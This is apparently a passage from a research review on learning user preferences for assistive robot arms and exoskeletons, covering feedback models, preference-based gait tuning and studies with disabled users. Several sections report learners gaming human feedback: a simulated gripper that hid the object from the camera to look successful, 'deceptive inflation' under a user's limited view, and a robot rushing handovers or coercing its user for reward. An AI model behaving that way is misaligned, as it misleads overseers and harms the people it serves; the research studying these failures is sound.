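The learning rule of Losey and colleagues changes the weights only when someone pushes the arm. Other software treats an uncorrected movement as a good one, which provides many more labels without any work from the user. Wang and colleagues point out that missed corrections do more harm than needless ones in such software, because a missed correction teaches the robot that a failure was correct, while a needless one still gives it an example that ends in the right place.

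The figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that designers should be more cautious about reading silence as approval when the robot is poor, although the paper advises more caution when it is good. If the published rates of missed and needless corrections are right, failures made up about 26% of uncorrected trials with the poor robot and 1% with the good one, or 11% and 3% if the denominators were swapped. Silence is less reliable with a poor robot mainly because it fails more often, which gives its supervisor more failures to overlook. An assistive robot is likely to fit its user worst when it has just arrived, so it should learn least from her silence then.

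How strongly a lack of correction suggests approval also depends on whether the user can object. Suppose a woman with good use of her arms pushes the robot after 90% of bad handovers and 2% of good ones. If the robot treats good and bad handovers as equally likely beforehand, one handover without a push raises the probability of "good" to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.10) = 0.91. If a weak shoulder lets her correct only 30% of bad handovers, the probability should rise only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) = 0.58. After three uncorrected handovers of the same kind, a robot that wrongly uses the 90% figure would calculate a 99.9% probability that she approves, when the correct figure is 73%. It would overestimate approval most for the users least able to object.

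People also differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. In their model, a trainer misjudges a movement with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after a movement she thinks is right, and with probability μ₋ after one she thinks is wrong. Then

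P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

With ε = 0.05, a trainer who usually punishes mistakes and otherwise says nothing (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1) is silent after 86% of right movements and 14% of wrong ones. For a trainer who usually rewards success and ignores mistakes, these figures are reversed. A robot that mistakes one kind of trainer for the other will therefore learn the opposite of what she means from her silence.

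In the first two studies, silence indicated disapproval in 125 of 227 training sessions and approval in only six. In most of the others, trainers usually responded to both right and wrong movements. Some participants came from dog-training groups, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour. In a later study with online workers, most people gave both rewards and punishments, but when the learner looked like a robot, silence still meant disapproval in 21 of 213 sessions and approval in none. These trainers had a reward button, so not pressing it could signal disapproval. Someone who can only push a robot arm away has no separate way to praise it, so her silence is more likely to mean that she is satisfied.

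To estimate how often its user gives feedback, a robot could start with a few harmless movements that are clearly good or bad, such as stopping the cup well out of reach, and count her responses. A simple "that was fine" switch would also let the robot distinguish approval from silence, though she would have to take one more action per handover.

### Feedback that depends on the robot's past behaviour

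MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. Each worker first watched the dog do the task twice, behaving either badly, acceptably or well both times. The dog then took the acceptable route for everyone, and the researchers recorded the workers' feedback on its first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated this step +10 on average if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18 if it had behaved acceptably and −11 if it had behaved well.

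So people partly judge an action by whether it improves on what they have come to expect. The *advantage* of an action expresses this:

A(a) = Q(a) − V,

where Q(a) is the value of doing a now and V is the average value of what the robot currently does. Suppose the woman gives a value of 1 to a cup that stops 30 cm away, 2 to one that stops at 15 cm and 3 to one that stops at 5 cm. If the arm has been stopping at 30 cm, a stop at 15 cm earns 2 − 1 = +1. If it has been stopping at 5 cm, the same stop earns 2 − 3 = −1. Software that stores these answers as fixed ratings will conclude that she is inconsistent.

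TAMER, an older method, treats feedback as a fixed rating of the action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can go wrong when they used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, then to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for this, it started to move. The single reward was lower than the total it had learned to expect for staying still, so the software lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving forward.

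COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) interprets feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the robot's current behaviour. Positive feedback makes the robot more likely to repeat an action, and negative feedback makes it less likely. As the robot adopts an action, the action's advantage falls towards zero, so the user can stop praising it without undoing what the robot has learned. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but one of the researchers who developed COACH did the training. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour whether feedback expresses a reward, the right action or an advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three. The proof does not cover a person who switches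 between these kinds of feedback during a session.

The software must also match each response to the moment it refers to. COACH applied feedback to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier, a delay based on human reaction times of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Someone who operates a switch with difficulty might take two seconds to respond. If the arm moves at 20 cm a second, the software would apply her "stop there" to a point 36 cm past the one she meant. The delay should therefore be measured and set for each user.

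When a user compares two movements, she judges them against each other rather than against her expectations, which avoids part of the problem. Remarks and ratings during daily use take less of her time but don't have this advantage.

### Praise and encouragement

People may also give more praise than a robot's performance warrants. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending positive and negative messages. On average, 70% of the messages were positive. Most participants favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought she would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped criticizing her because she showed no immediate reaction.

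Too much praise can stop a robot from finishing its task. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits". Suppose the woman encourages the arm with a reward of 1 at every step as it moves near her, and completing the handover brings a reward of 3 and ends the episode. A learning robot usually multiplies each later reward by a factor γ per step, so circling forever is worth

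1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.5 this comes to 2, and the robot hands over the cup. With γ = 0.9 it comes to 10, and the robot keeps circling to collect more praise. Giving future rewards less weight solves the problem here, but makes it harder for the robot to learn tasks whose benefits come late. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone found that generally positive human rewards can cause trouble even in tasks with no end point.

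The participants also used their messages to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described the messages as feedback. They could attach a message to an object, and 15 of the 18 praised a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf. This only makes sense as a hint to pick it up, but the software treated it as praise for whatever Sophie had just done. The woman with the cup might likewise say "good" as the arm starts to come down, to encourage it to continue.

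Thomaz and colleagues proposed an "undo" response, in which the robot reverses its last action after criticism so that the person sees an effect immediately. An arm that backs away when its user objects would also be safer than one that only records the objection. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, the robot should also make its intentions visible, for example by looking at the object it plans to use next. The page reports that an agent designed around people's teaching habits learned faster and more effectively. But the people in these experiments were teaching a character on a screen, and someone who relies on a robot to eat may give it less praise.

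### Outcomes the supervisor cannot see

An honest and attentive supervisor can still approve a failure if it looks like a success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people comparing clips approved. The robot could learn this without intending to deceive them, because training reinforced whatever they approved. The researchers fixed the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge.

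Users of assistive robots can misjudge what a robot has done because they often can't see all of it. A woman in a wheelchair may be unable to turn and look behind her, and nobody can see a spoon under their own chin. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed what a robot learns from a person with a limited view. Their examples involve a software assistant that can hide error messages, but the mathematics also applies to assistive robots.

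They assume that the person sees observations o, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the expected reward under that belief. Write G(s) for the true reward of a sequence of events s, and B(s | o) for the probability she gives to s after seeing o. Standard software then learns

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all sequences s.

Suppose a robot brings water to a person who can't see the floor behind her chair. A careful delivery is worth 3. A fast delivery is worth 5 if nothing spills and −5 if water spills on that floor. Spills happen half the time, so a fast delivery is worth 0 on average, but she thinks they happen only 10% of the time. To her, a fast delivery appears to be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, so she prefers it, and the robot learns to be fast. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the robot's behaviour looks better than the behaviour that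 is actually best because the person overestimates it more.

The user can also be too suspicious. Suppose the careful delivery takes place behind her, and she wrongly thinks it has a 30% chance of a spill that would reduce its value by 5, so it appears to be worth only 1.5. A slower route in full view is actually worth less than the careful delivery, but she correctly values it at 2, so she chooses it and the robot learns a worse delivery. This is *overjustification*, in which the robot gives up real value to make a better impression. With an assistive robot, though, the user may value being able to watch the cup for its own sake. If so, that belongs in her reward function, and the visible route may really be better.

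Lang and colleagues proved that when events fully determine observations, any behaviour that this feedback wrongly ranks as best must involve at least one of these two failures, compared with a truly best behaviour that the feedback ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem.

A robot can learn better behaviour if it models what the person sees and believes. In four simulated cases, the standard method never learned the best behaviour, while the method that modelled the person's view learned it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. No real users took part, and the software knew exactly what the simulated person believed. The researchers proved that small errors about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided that the person's feedback is enough to identify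 the reward.

Even a robot that understands the woman's beliefs perfectly often can't work out her preferences from her feedback. If every fast delivery looks the same to her, her answers show only that she values it at 4 on average. She might assign a reward of 5 to a clean delivery and −5 to a spill, but a reward of 4 for both fits equally well, and would mean that spills don't matter to her. No amount of feedback from her chair can distinguish these two explanations. This problem comes from what the person can observe, unlike the missing features discussed in the theory section.

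Somebody has to look behind the chair at least occasionally. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements that are hard to obtain, based on a full view, with many easy ones based on a partial view, much as the 2016 paper proposed for the cleaning robot. If fast deliveries spill half the time, a carer who checks the floor after two of them has a 75% chance of finding at least one spill. A camera or mirror could let the user check for herself.

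Another program could also act as a second judge. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes *debate*, a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. One system defends its answer, another system, often a copy of the first, challenges it, and a person watches both and decides. For a robot, the challenger might show the user a camera image of the wet floor and point out that the quick delivery caused it. The challenger would have to see what the user can't, and a copy of the robot's software might overlook the same things the robot does. Wang and colleagues' set-up would be suitable for testing this idea, because the experimenters know which trials will fail and can count how many more failures people catch with a second judge.

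### When the robot changes its supervisor

The robot's behaviour also affects how much feedback people give. In Thomaz and colleagues' study, participants sent more messages per action as the session went on, apparently because they realized that their feedback was helping. In other experiments, trainers gave less feedback over time. Knox et al. (2012) tested whether an agent could get more feedback by choosing actions it rated as worse, and Loftin and colleagues report that these mistakes can increase the rate of feedback.

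Wang and colleagues make a similar proposal for a different reason. They suggest that designers consider having robots make occasional deliberate, low-stakes mistakes, so that people make fewer needless corrections to a good robot. Their proposal depends on the disputed finding about needless corrections. It would also be bad for many users of assistive robots, who would get worse help and have to put effort into dealing with the deliberate mistakes. A robot that needs more feedback could ask for it instead.

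Changing what someone wants is a more serious concern. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that when a person supplies the reward, a system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. An assistive robot could do this without a sophisticated plan. If it counts silence as approval and practises to increase its reward, a handover will score well if it ends before the woman has time to push or if she has given up correcting it. Her feedback would then improve even though her preference had not changed.

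Her preference could also change. If the arm always stops at 15 cm, she may get used to that distance and come to prefer it, even though she would have liked 5 cm better had she tried it. People also discover what they like through experience, so this is not necessarily manipulation. Designers would need to distinguish a preference she formed by trying different handovers from one she formed because the robot offered only one.

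None of the experiments described in this section measured people's preferences before and after they used a robot, so they can't show whether this happens. The theory doesn't settle it either, because Lang and colleagues assume that the person's reward function is fixed. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning people to two groups whose robots stop at different distances, and asking everyone to compare the same set of handovers before the trial, after a month, and again after trying the alternatives. If each group's preferences moved towards its own robot's distance and then moved back, familiarity would be a likely explanation. This test would be especially valuable for users with dementia, who may not remember what they wanted before the robot arrived.

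One safeguard in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is to learn the reward function beforehand and keep it fixed while the robot practises. The robot could then gain nothing by influencing the user's answers, but it also couldn't adapt when her shoulder got worse. A compromise would be to update the reward function only in separate sessions, where the robot shows her a varied set of handovers, including some it has stopped using.

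## Worn devices: stated preference beside bodily measurement

Worn devices act directly on the body, so researchers can check a wearer's stated preference against physical measurements. An *exoskeleton* is a motorized frame strapped to the limbs, and a *powered prosthesis* is a motorized replacement for a missing limb. A researcher can ask the wearer which of two settings she prefers and measure how each affects her body. A breathing mask measures how much energy she uses, electrodes measure how hard her muscles work, and force sensors measure whether she loads both legs equally.

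These measurements show whether following her preference also helps her body. They are not her true reward function, since she may gladly use a little more energy to feel steadier.

Energy use is a useful check on stated preference only if the device leaves the wearer some of the work. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured energy use in people walking in Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorized joints built for people who have lost the use of their legs. The measurements didn't show what the wearers preferred, because Atalante moves the legs without effort from the wearer. Comparisons between preference and energy use therefore come from lighter devices that add to the wearer's strength.

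### Choosing between two ways of walking

ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes the usual procedure for an exoskeleton. Software selects two patterns of assistance, the wearer chooses one, and the software presents another for comparison. CoSpar, which Tucker and colleagues tested on Atalante, works similarly.

1. The software draws one plausible reward function at random from its current belief and selects the gait, or way of walking, that scores highest under it.
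2. The wearer walks until she is ready to say whether she liked this gait more or less than the previous one. She can also say that she has no preference.
3. If she wants, she suggests a change, such as slightly longer steps. The software records her suggestion as better than the gait she has just tried.
4. The software updates its belief and returns to step 1.

Like CMA-ES-IG, CoSpar tends to offer better movements as it learns, which matters more to someone wearing the robot than to someone watching it. The wearer compares each new gait with the previous one, so she doesn't have to try two new gaits for every answer. Tucker and colleagues didn't ask about gaits before that because people had difficulty remembering more than two.

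The first experiment tested one setting, step length, on three able-bodied participants, with 15 values between 8 and 18 cm. After 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that the software rated best, average and worst, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the software's, which would happen by chance once in 216 attempts. One participant then successfully repeated the experiment with two settings at a time. The three gaits in each ranking were meant to be far apart in quality, so the experiment shows that the software found roughly the right settings, but not that it found each person's favourite.

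Adding settings caused a computing problem, because CoSpar updates its estimate for every possible gait after each trial, and six settings with ten levels each make a million gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with LineCoSpar in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. LineCoSpar draws a random line through the current best gait in the space of settings, and updates its estimates only for the points on that line and the gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten points per line, that is at most 68 gaits on the 30th trial.

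The researchers tested LineCoSpar with six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton. The six settings were the length, duration, width and height of the steps and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions. Thirty trials took about an hour. The researchers then compared each person's predicted best gait with four random ones, without telling the participants that the test had begun. Participants preferred the predicted gait in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times out of four, and one chose it only once.

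Later systems had similar results. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, wearers preferred the learned settings to random ones 88% of the time after fewer than 50 queries. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds and report 90.7% accuracy. Beating a random setting is a modest test, though, because if people made no mistakes, a gait that was better than 83% of the alternatives would win 83% of such comparisons on average. These results show that a wearer's answers can lead to a good setting in about an hour, but not that it is the wearer's favourite.

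Tucker and colleagues also looked for a physical measure that would explain the preferences. In a *statically stable* gait, the wearer's weight stays over the supporting foot or feet. In a more *dynamic* gait, the body tips forward from one step into the next. They concluded that measures favouring dynamic gaits captured the preferences of five of the six people, but their figures only partly support this. For two of the five, the simplest such measure predicted 50% and 37.5% of choices, no better than guessing. A formula with several terms, fitted each time to the other participants' data, predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the five people's choices.

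For the sixth person, that formula was right only 12.5% of the time, while the opposite measure, which favours static stability, was right every time. A device tuned to the majority would have steered this person towards the wrong gaits. This is small but direct evidence that users differ enough to need their own labels.

### Wearers with paraplegia

Tucker (2023), in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, repeated the procedure with two of Atalante's intended users, both with complete motor paraplegia. One had used the exoskeleton for more than 300 hours and the other for fewer than 30. The procedure tuned three settings: step length, steps per minute, and how far the device shifted the user's weight forwards or backwards.

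The work took two two-hour sessions on separate days, with a five-minute break every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores. In the first session, the software explored widely for 15 trials, and each wearer labelled the gaits "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant that a gait felt unsafe or that the wearer never wanted to repeat it, and the software was designed to avoid gaits it predicted would get that label. In the second session, LineCoSpar searched for the best gait over 15 trials for one person and 25 for the other. At the end, each walked with the predicted best gait without being told what it was, and both called it "good".

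This is much weaker evidence of accuracy than the earlier tests, because each person judged only one final gait and might have liked many others too. The operator, not the wearer, also decided when to stop the search. The test does show that people with paraplegia can complete this kind of tuning in a manageable number of trials. The two participants' preferences looked similar after the first session, but their best gaits differed after the second, with steps of about 11 cm for one and 13 cm for the other. Two people are too few to tell whether the difference came from experience, level of injury or taste.

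People with complete spinal injuries usually have little or no feeling in their legs. These two wearers presumably judged the gaits by their balance and by what they felt above the injury, whereas an able-bodied volunteer also feels each foot land. Using a prior from able-bodied wearers could therefore be risky, even if the two groups' average preferences look similar.

### Wearers who tune the device themselves

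A wearer can also adjust the settings directly instead of answering the software's questions. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, studied this with exoskeletons on both ankles. Participants adjusted the strength and timing of the device's strongest push while they walked, without seeing the values. Exoskeleton Report's *letting exoskeleton users choose their own settings dynamic walking 2020* (2022) reports 24 participants.

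Exoskeleton wearers reliably found their preferred settings by feel, according to *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They tested an average of 25.6 settings in the first block of trials. Schäfer and colleagues' comparison of the two studies implies that they spent about five seconds on each, so one search took between two and three minutes. Engineers commonly use height and weight to tune such devices, but neither affected the preferred settings, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

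Researchers can judge how precise a preference is by checking how closely the wearer repeats it. Suppose a wearer sets the push at 50%, 52% and 51% of her stride on three attempts, and the setting that saves her the most energy is 51.5%. Her preference and the measurement don't meaningfully disagree, because the gap between them is smaller than the variation in her own choices. If the best setting for energy were 60%, the disagreement would need an explanation.

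A preference can be repeatable within a session and still change over months or between activities. Ingraham and colleagues therefore also examined the effects of walking speed and time in the device. Experience may also matter. Among three non-disabled people in Tucker's thesis, the preferences of the two more experienced wearers depended most on step duration and the sideways tilt of the pelvis, while the newcomer's depended most on its forward tilt. A newcomer might worry more about tipping over, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

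Activity has a clearer effect on preference. In *Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* (2025), people lifting weights tended to prefer strong help with heavy weights and weak help with light ones, so a single setting would suit them badly for at least part of the day. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) addresses this by learning preferences across situations, and tests the method on nine healthy adults wearing ankle or elbow exoskeletons. The ankle device alone had 25 levels of torque, or turning force, and 31 timings, for 775 combinations. Nobody could try them all at every speed, so the software has to assume that preferences change gradually between similar situations.

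### Preferred settings and energy use

The main alternative to asking the wearer is to tune the device to improve a bodily measurement. Liu and colleagues describe how Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this for energy use. The wearer only had to walk while the software tried different patterns of assistance, estimated her energy use from her breath, and used the search method CMA-ES to find patterns that reduced it.

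Tuning a device from breath measurements spares the wearer the effort of judging settings but takes a lot of walking. The measurements are noisy and respond slowly to a new setting, so each one takes time. The participants in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* were three able-bodied experts, each with more than 70 hours of experience in such experiments. Someone who tires after ten minutes of walking couldn't take part in the same way. Tuning by preference can also be tiring, according to the survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), but each answer takes seconds.

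In 2022, Ingraham's team did not yet know how preferences affect energy use and muscle activity (University of Michigan, 2022). Schäfer and colleagues have since partly answered this by measuring energy use in the same people who chose the settings. Eleven healthy adults who had never worn an exoskeleton walked on a treadmill in a hip device. They used a thumbstick to adjust four timings within each stride, such as when the motors switched from pushing the thigh back to pulling it forward. The researchers fixed the strength of the assistance. Participants took an average of 10.9 minutes to find the settings they liked, a quarter of the time it took to tune two settings for energy use in an earlier study.

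The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of the stride. Energy use fell by at least 12% for each person and by 16.6% on average, compared with wearing the device with no motor assistance. Schäfer and colleagues estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the device. Liu and colleagues found that preferred settings reduced energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking, and also lowered heart rate and muscle activity.

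Next, Schäfer and colleagues moved each timing 4% or 8% of a stride earlier or later, one at a time. At the pace these people walked, 8% is slightly less than a tenth of a second. None of the four timings had a significant effect on energy use over this range. A wearer could therefore be some distance from the most energy-efficient setting and use very little extra energy. *Optimized hip–knee–ankle exoskeleton assistance at a range of walking speeds* provides similar evidence. Software tuned the devices for energy use and produced different torques for different people, but the savings were consistent.

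An earlier experiment with a hip exoskeleton, *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, found that people did not prefer the timings that saved them the most energy. This is less favourable to preference than the later result, but the two are compatible, because preference can lead a wearer to a setting that saves plenty of energy without ranking all the good settings by energy saved. In the earlier experiment, the timing that was best on average also gave people 60% to 85% of the saving they could get from their own best timing. A good factory setting could therefore provide most of the energy saving, and the case for asking each wearer would rest mainly on comfort and the other things she notices.

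None of this research shows that a person's preferred setting saves as much energy as their measured optimum. Schäfer and colleagues tested only small changes around each preference and didn't search for the optimum. The settings their participants preferred tended to start pulling the thigh forward later than the settings in two studies that had tuned for energy, by 5.5% and 11.6% of the stride. But those studies involved different people and devices.

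### Explaining a disagreement

Suppose setting A saves a wearer 18% of her energy and setting B saves her 15%, but she prefers B. She may care about something the breathing mask doesn't measure. If B feels steadier and she understands the choice, she values that steadiness more than three percentage points of energy, and the device should give her B.

Bodily measurements can miss what people dislike about a powered prosthetic knee. *Effects of a Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis on Intact Joint Biomechanics* reviews studies in which powered knees or ankles increased walking speed or made movement more symmetrical, although other results were mixed. In one study of a powered knee, four of ten people asked to stop using it because it was heavy, noisy and difficult to operate. They were judging the whole device rather than one setting, but measurements of symmetry or energy would not capture its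 noise, however well the knee was tuned.

Feeling in control may matter too. Schäfer and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 1, how much they felt in control of their own movements. The average rating was 0.80 when the motors gave no assistance and 0.49 with the settings participants had just chosen. Participants could choose when the device helped but not how strongly. If they could have set the strength, some might have accepted a smaller saving for more control.

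The other explanation is that the wearer has not yet adapted. A newcomer to walking with a motor at the hip may resist a push that they would later learn to use. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before more training stopped producing significant savings. Their own participants chose their settings after about five minutes of familiarization and at most 16 minutes of tuning. They all started from the same settings, and some tried only earlier or only later values of a timing, so a few may have stopped before reaching settings they would have liked better.

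*A Shank Angle-Based Control System Enables Soft Exoskeleton* (2025) compares three experienced wearers of a soft ankle exoskeleton with novices. With assistance, the experienced wearers used 10.6% less energy than without the device, and the novices used 6.75% less. Wearing the device unpowered raised energy use by 1.35% for the experienced wearers and 5.56% for the novices, so switching on the assistance lowered energy use by about 12 percentage points in both groups. The experienced wearers seem to have saved more energy because they were better at walking in the suit, not because they made better use of its assistance. Since they were different people from the novices, the comparison can't show that practice caused the difference.

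Both explanations imply that the wearer should get B on the first day, but they differ on whether the device should offer A again later. To find out, researchers could have her practice with both settings over several sessions, in equal amounts so that she doesn't come to prefer one just because it is more familiar. They would then measure both again and ask her to choose without telling her which is which.

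| Result after practice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She still chooses B, A still saves more energy, and B is better for balance, pressure on the skin or comfort | She values something that the energy measurement leaves out |
| She switches to A, which now saves more than it did before | Her body had not adapted to A |
| She switches to A, although its saving has not changed | She needed time to feel at ease with A |
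| She still chooses B, which now saves as much as A | The first measurement was misleading for a practised wearer |
| Her choice changes from one attempt to the next | The difference is too small for her to notice or care about |

Researchers should also ask her separately which setting takes less effort, because the earlier hip study raised the possibility that people cannot sense their energy use. If she wrongly believes that B is easier, her choice of B may not reflect a wish for comfort. Telling her the measured saving and letting her choose again would help separate a mistaken belief from a considered preference. Starting each search from a random setting would show whether she had chosen B only because it was close to where she began.

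Such a test could cover many prosthesis settings. In *Modeling the biomechanical features affecting the metabolic rate of walking*, 13 people with a below-knee amputation walked with 16 combinations of foot stiffness and motor power while researchers measured their energy use, muscle activity and movement. If wearers also ranked the combinations at the start and again after a month, researchers could see whether each person's ranking moved towards the measurements, the measurements moved towards the ranking, or the two still differed.

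*Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* combines muscle activity, discomfort and preference during lifting into one score by putting them on a common scale and adding them up. For a medium weight, the combined score led to 73% assistance instead of the midpoint between low and high. A single score gives the device a definite setting, but a designer has to decide how much each part counts, and so settles any conflict between the wearer's preference and her muscle activity for her. When the reason for the conflict is unknown, it seems better to keep the two results separate and let her choose again once she has had time to practise.

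## Studies with disabled people and carers: effort, control and who gives the feedback

Most volunteers in the laboratory studies could have picked up the cup themselves. Studies with disabled people are smaller and often rely on videos or interviews, but they give better evidence of how much effort feedback takes for someone who would depend on the robot, and which decisions they would want to make themselves.

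### Three ways to ask

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them. The participants scored an average of 48 out of 91 on a standard scale of physical independence, but their scores for communication and social understanding were close to the maximum. They watched videos of a wheeled robot with one arm fetching objects for a meal and bringing them to a user. They then gave feedback on how fast the robot moved, how often it announced what it was doing, and how far it stayed from the user.

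Each participant gave feedback in three ways, in an order that varied between people. In the questionnaire, they chose levels for the settings in seven situations. In the pairwise comparisons, they repeatedly picked the better of two configurations for up to 30 minutes. For the remarks, they watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they thought of it.

| Method | What participants completed | Average time |
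|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Levels for all seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Remarks | Between 4 and 226 words of comment | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparison | About 41 of 153 comparisons | 30 min, the limit |

Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard survey of burdens such as mental demand, physical demand and frustration. They rated remarks as less demanding than comparisons on every scale. Remarks were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but scored slightly worse on overall effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute this last difference to one person who had to give remarks straight after the comparisons, while still exhausted. In the abstract, they write that remarks reduced workload "significantly", but they report no significance test.

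### From a remark to a rule

A remark such as "that scared me" doesn't tell a robot which setting to change. Shankar and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to work this out in stages:

1. The model reads the remarks along with the user's diagnosis, mobility aids and way of operating technology. It sorts this information under the headings of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe a person's abilities, surroundings and habits.
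2. For each stage of the task, it writes down a default level for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a large one when it approaches from the side, because the user dislikes having it in her personal space.
3. It turns these statements into one *decision tree* per setting, which is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a level. In the example, the tree asks whether the robot is approaching from the side. If so, the distance is large, and otherwise it is medium.
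4. The software repeats the whole process ten times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores the ten results, and the software keeps the best. If none is perfect, it asks a person to review them.

The second model checks only the form of the trees: each question must test one observable condition and have separate branches for yes and no, and every path must end in a permitted level. When the researchers deliberately added such errors to 360 sets of trees, the model's scores were about 97% accurate. But a tree that made the robot rush towards a frightened user could still get full marks, so the human checks matter more.

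Two experts compared the trees with the 42 preferences that the first model had inferred and found all 42 in them. Three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning and the finished policies favourably. Their three ratings fell within one point of each other on 93% of items for the reasoning and 90% for the policies. The participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them and that they would use the robot.

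This approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant judged only the policy based on her own remarks. In the study by Canal and colleagues, some people thought a robot was following their preferences when it was ignoring them. A stricter test would show each participant her own policy and someone else's, without saying which was which.

### What the time measurements show

The study shows that remarks are much less tiring than comparing every pair, but a designer would seldom ask for every pair. Comparing all 153 pairs among 18 options would take almost two hours at the participants' pace of about 44 seconds each. A robot that selects its queries needs far fewer. Ten well-chosen comparisons would take about seven minutes, a minute longer than the remarks, and the 16 answers estimated in the theory section would take about 12 minutes. Shankar and colleagues say that even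 selected comparisons demand too much of these users, but they didn't test any.

But ten comparisons might not be enough here, because a user's wishes may differ between situations. If each of the three settings has three levels and each situation is unrelated to the others, the robot has to learn 21 separate levels. That requires about 33 bits of information, or at least 34 error-free answers, which would take 25 minutes. A user who says "stay further away whenever you come from my left" settles several of these levels in one sentence. Comparisons can match this only if the robot assumes in advance that situations are related.

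The questionnaire was faster than both, at about 12 seconds per level if participants answered for all 21. Shankar and colleagues object that researchers have to write a new questionnaire for each new thing the robot can do. But their software also needs an engineer to list the settings, their levels and the stages of the task, and a program could generate a questionnaire from that list. Remarks can capture complaints that a questionnaire doesn't ask about. If the woman with the cup says that the motor is too loud, no tree can change the noise, but an engineer can read her remark later.

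Nobody ran the resulting policies on a robot or compared them with policies from the other two methods. The study therefore measures how much effort each kind of feedback takes, but not how well the robot behaves afterwards. Distance is also hard to judge from a video, although Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people gave similar opinions of simple robot tasks on video and in person. They left out handovers and feeding, where the robot comes closest to the user.

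### How much the robot should decide

A robot that asks fewer questions has to decide more by itself. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), using a robot arm that fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose the piece of fruit, the angle at which the fork speared it, the angle at which the fork reached their mouth, and when the fork approached. In each of three other modes, the robot took over one of the last three decisions.

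Participants had no clear preference among these modes. They agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than a fully autonomous robot they had used earlier, but handing over one decision didn't help, perhaps because three remained. With ten people, the study could have detected only a strong preference. If they had simply voted between two of the modes, even an eight-to-two split would have been compatible with chance (p = 0.11).

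The researchers made the robot fail on purpose in some of the more autonomous trials but had tuned it so that the user's own choices worked, which favoured low autonomy. Participants said they would accept failures to pick up food about 30% of the time and failures at the mouth about 25% of the time. None of them noticed when the robot's deliberate error was to wait five extra seconds before approaching.

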